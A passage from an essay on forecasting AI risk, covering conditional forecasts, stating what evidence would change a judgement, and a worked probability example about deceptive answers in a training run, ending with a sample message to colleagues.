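A forecaster may know a lot about one part of a question and very little about another. An engineer might have a good sense of what will happen if companies train models as fast as they can, but no idea whether they will. She can then make a conditional forecast and let people who know more about the condition estimate how likely it is. Christiano did this when he put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers moved as quickly and easily as possible.

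Suppose he had added that the risk would be 10% if they moved more slowly (a made-up figure). A listener who thinks there is a 40% chance that they will go as fast as possible can work out an overall risk:

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%

A listener with no view about the companies still knows the probability is between 10% and 50%. Two conditional forecasts therefore give a range and show what someone would have to find out to narrow it.

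Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that people should examine the pathways to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind figures that only seem precise. Conditional forecasts make some of those assumptions visible while still giving numbers. McCaslin and colleagues built conditional trees that do this for extinction.

The condition in a conditional forecast has to be as clear as the event it predicts. "If models become powerful enough, they will deceive us" is as hard to refute as Omohundro's prediction about "sufficiently" advanced systems. Nobody can score a forecast whose condition isn't met, so a forecaster who attaches unlikely conditions to everything will never have a track record. A lower risk after a slowdown doesn't prove that the slowdown reduced it, for the reasons Alexander gives. Conditional forecasts are most useful when the conditions are the options the listener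 is about to choose between, because the choice will meet one of them.

### Naming what would end the silence

If a forecaster still prefers not to make a prediction, she can state what observation would lead her to make one, when she expects that observation, and what she would say after each possible result. ODNI similarly asks analysts to name, where appropriate, the indicators that would alter a judgement, and not to avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong.

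Suppose the researcher's team can test the model a tenth of the way through training. She thinks deceptive answers will already have increased in 80% of the runs that end badly, and in 10% of those that don't. If she starts with a 70% probability that this run will end badly, an increase would multiply her odds by eight and raise her forecast to 95%. No increase would lower it to 34%. Either result would change her forecast a lot, so she has a good reason to wait for the test if the team has no decision to make before then.

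If neither result would change what she says, she has no reason to wait for it. She also needs a date, because otherwise she could stay silent forever if the result never arrives. She could promise to give her best guess by the end of the week even if the test falls through. Forecasters already expect that even the best early warning signs of a takeover would leave most of their uncertainty in place, so "I'll tell you when we know more" is a poor answer to someone who has to decide this year.

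The researcher doesn't need to wait before saying something useful. Her colleagues may remember only one line of what she tells them, so she should start with the decision. Once they have written down their own estimates, she could send them this:

> We should run the extra deception tests. They are worth two days if the risk is above 10%, and I am fairly sure that it is. My best guess is a 70% chance that this run will increase deceptive answers on our agreed test by more than harmless fine-tuning would, though a careful person could say anything from 30% to 90%. I have read 100 of the 1,000 training examples, which I have attached, and they remind me of runs that went wrong, but I can't say why. If we remove the 50 worst examples first, my guess is 40%. We will test the model on Thursday, a tenth of the way through training. I will raise my guess to about 95% if deceptive answers have increased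 by then, and lower it to about 35% if they haven't. If there is no test by Friday, my 70% stands and you can score me on it.
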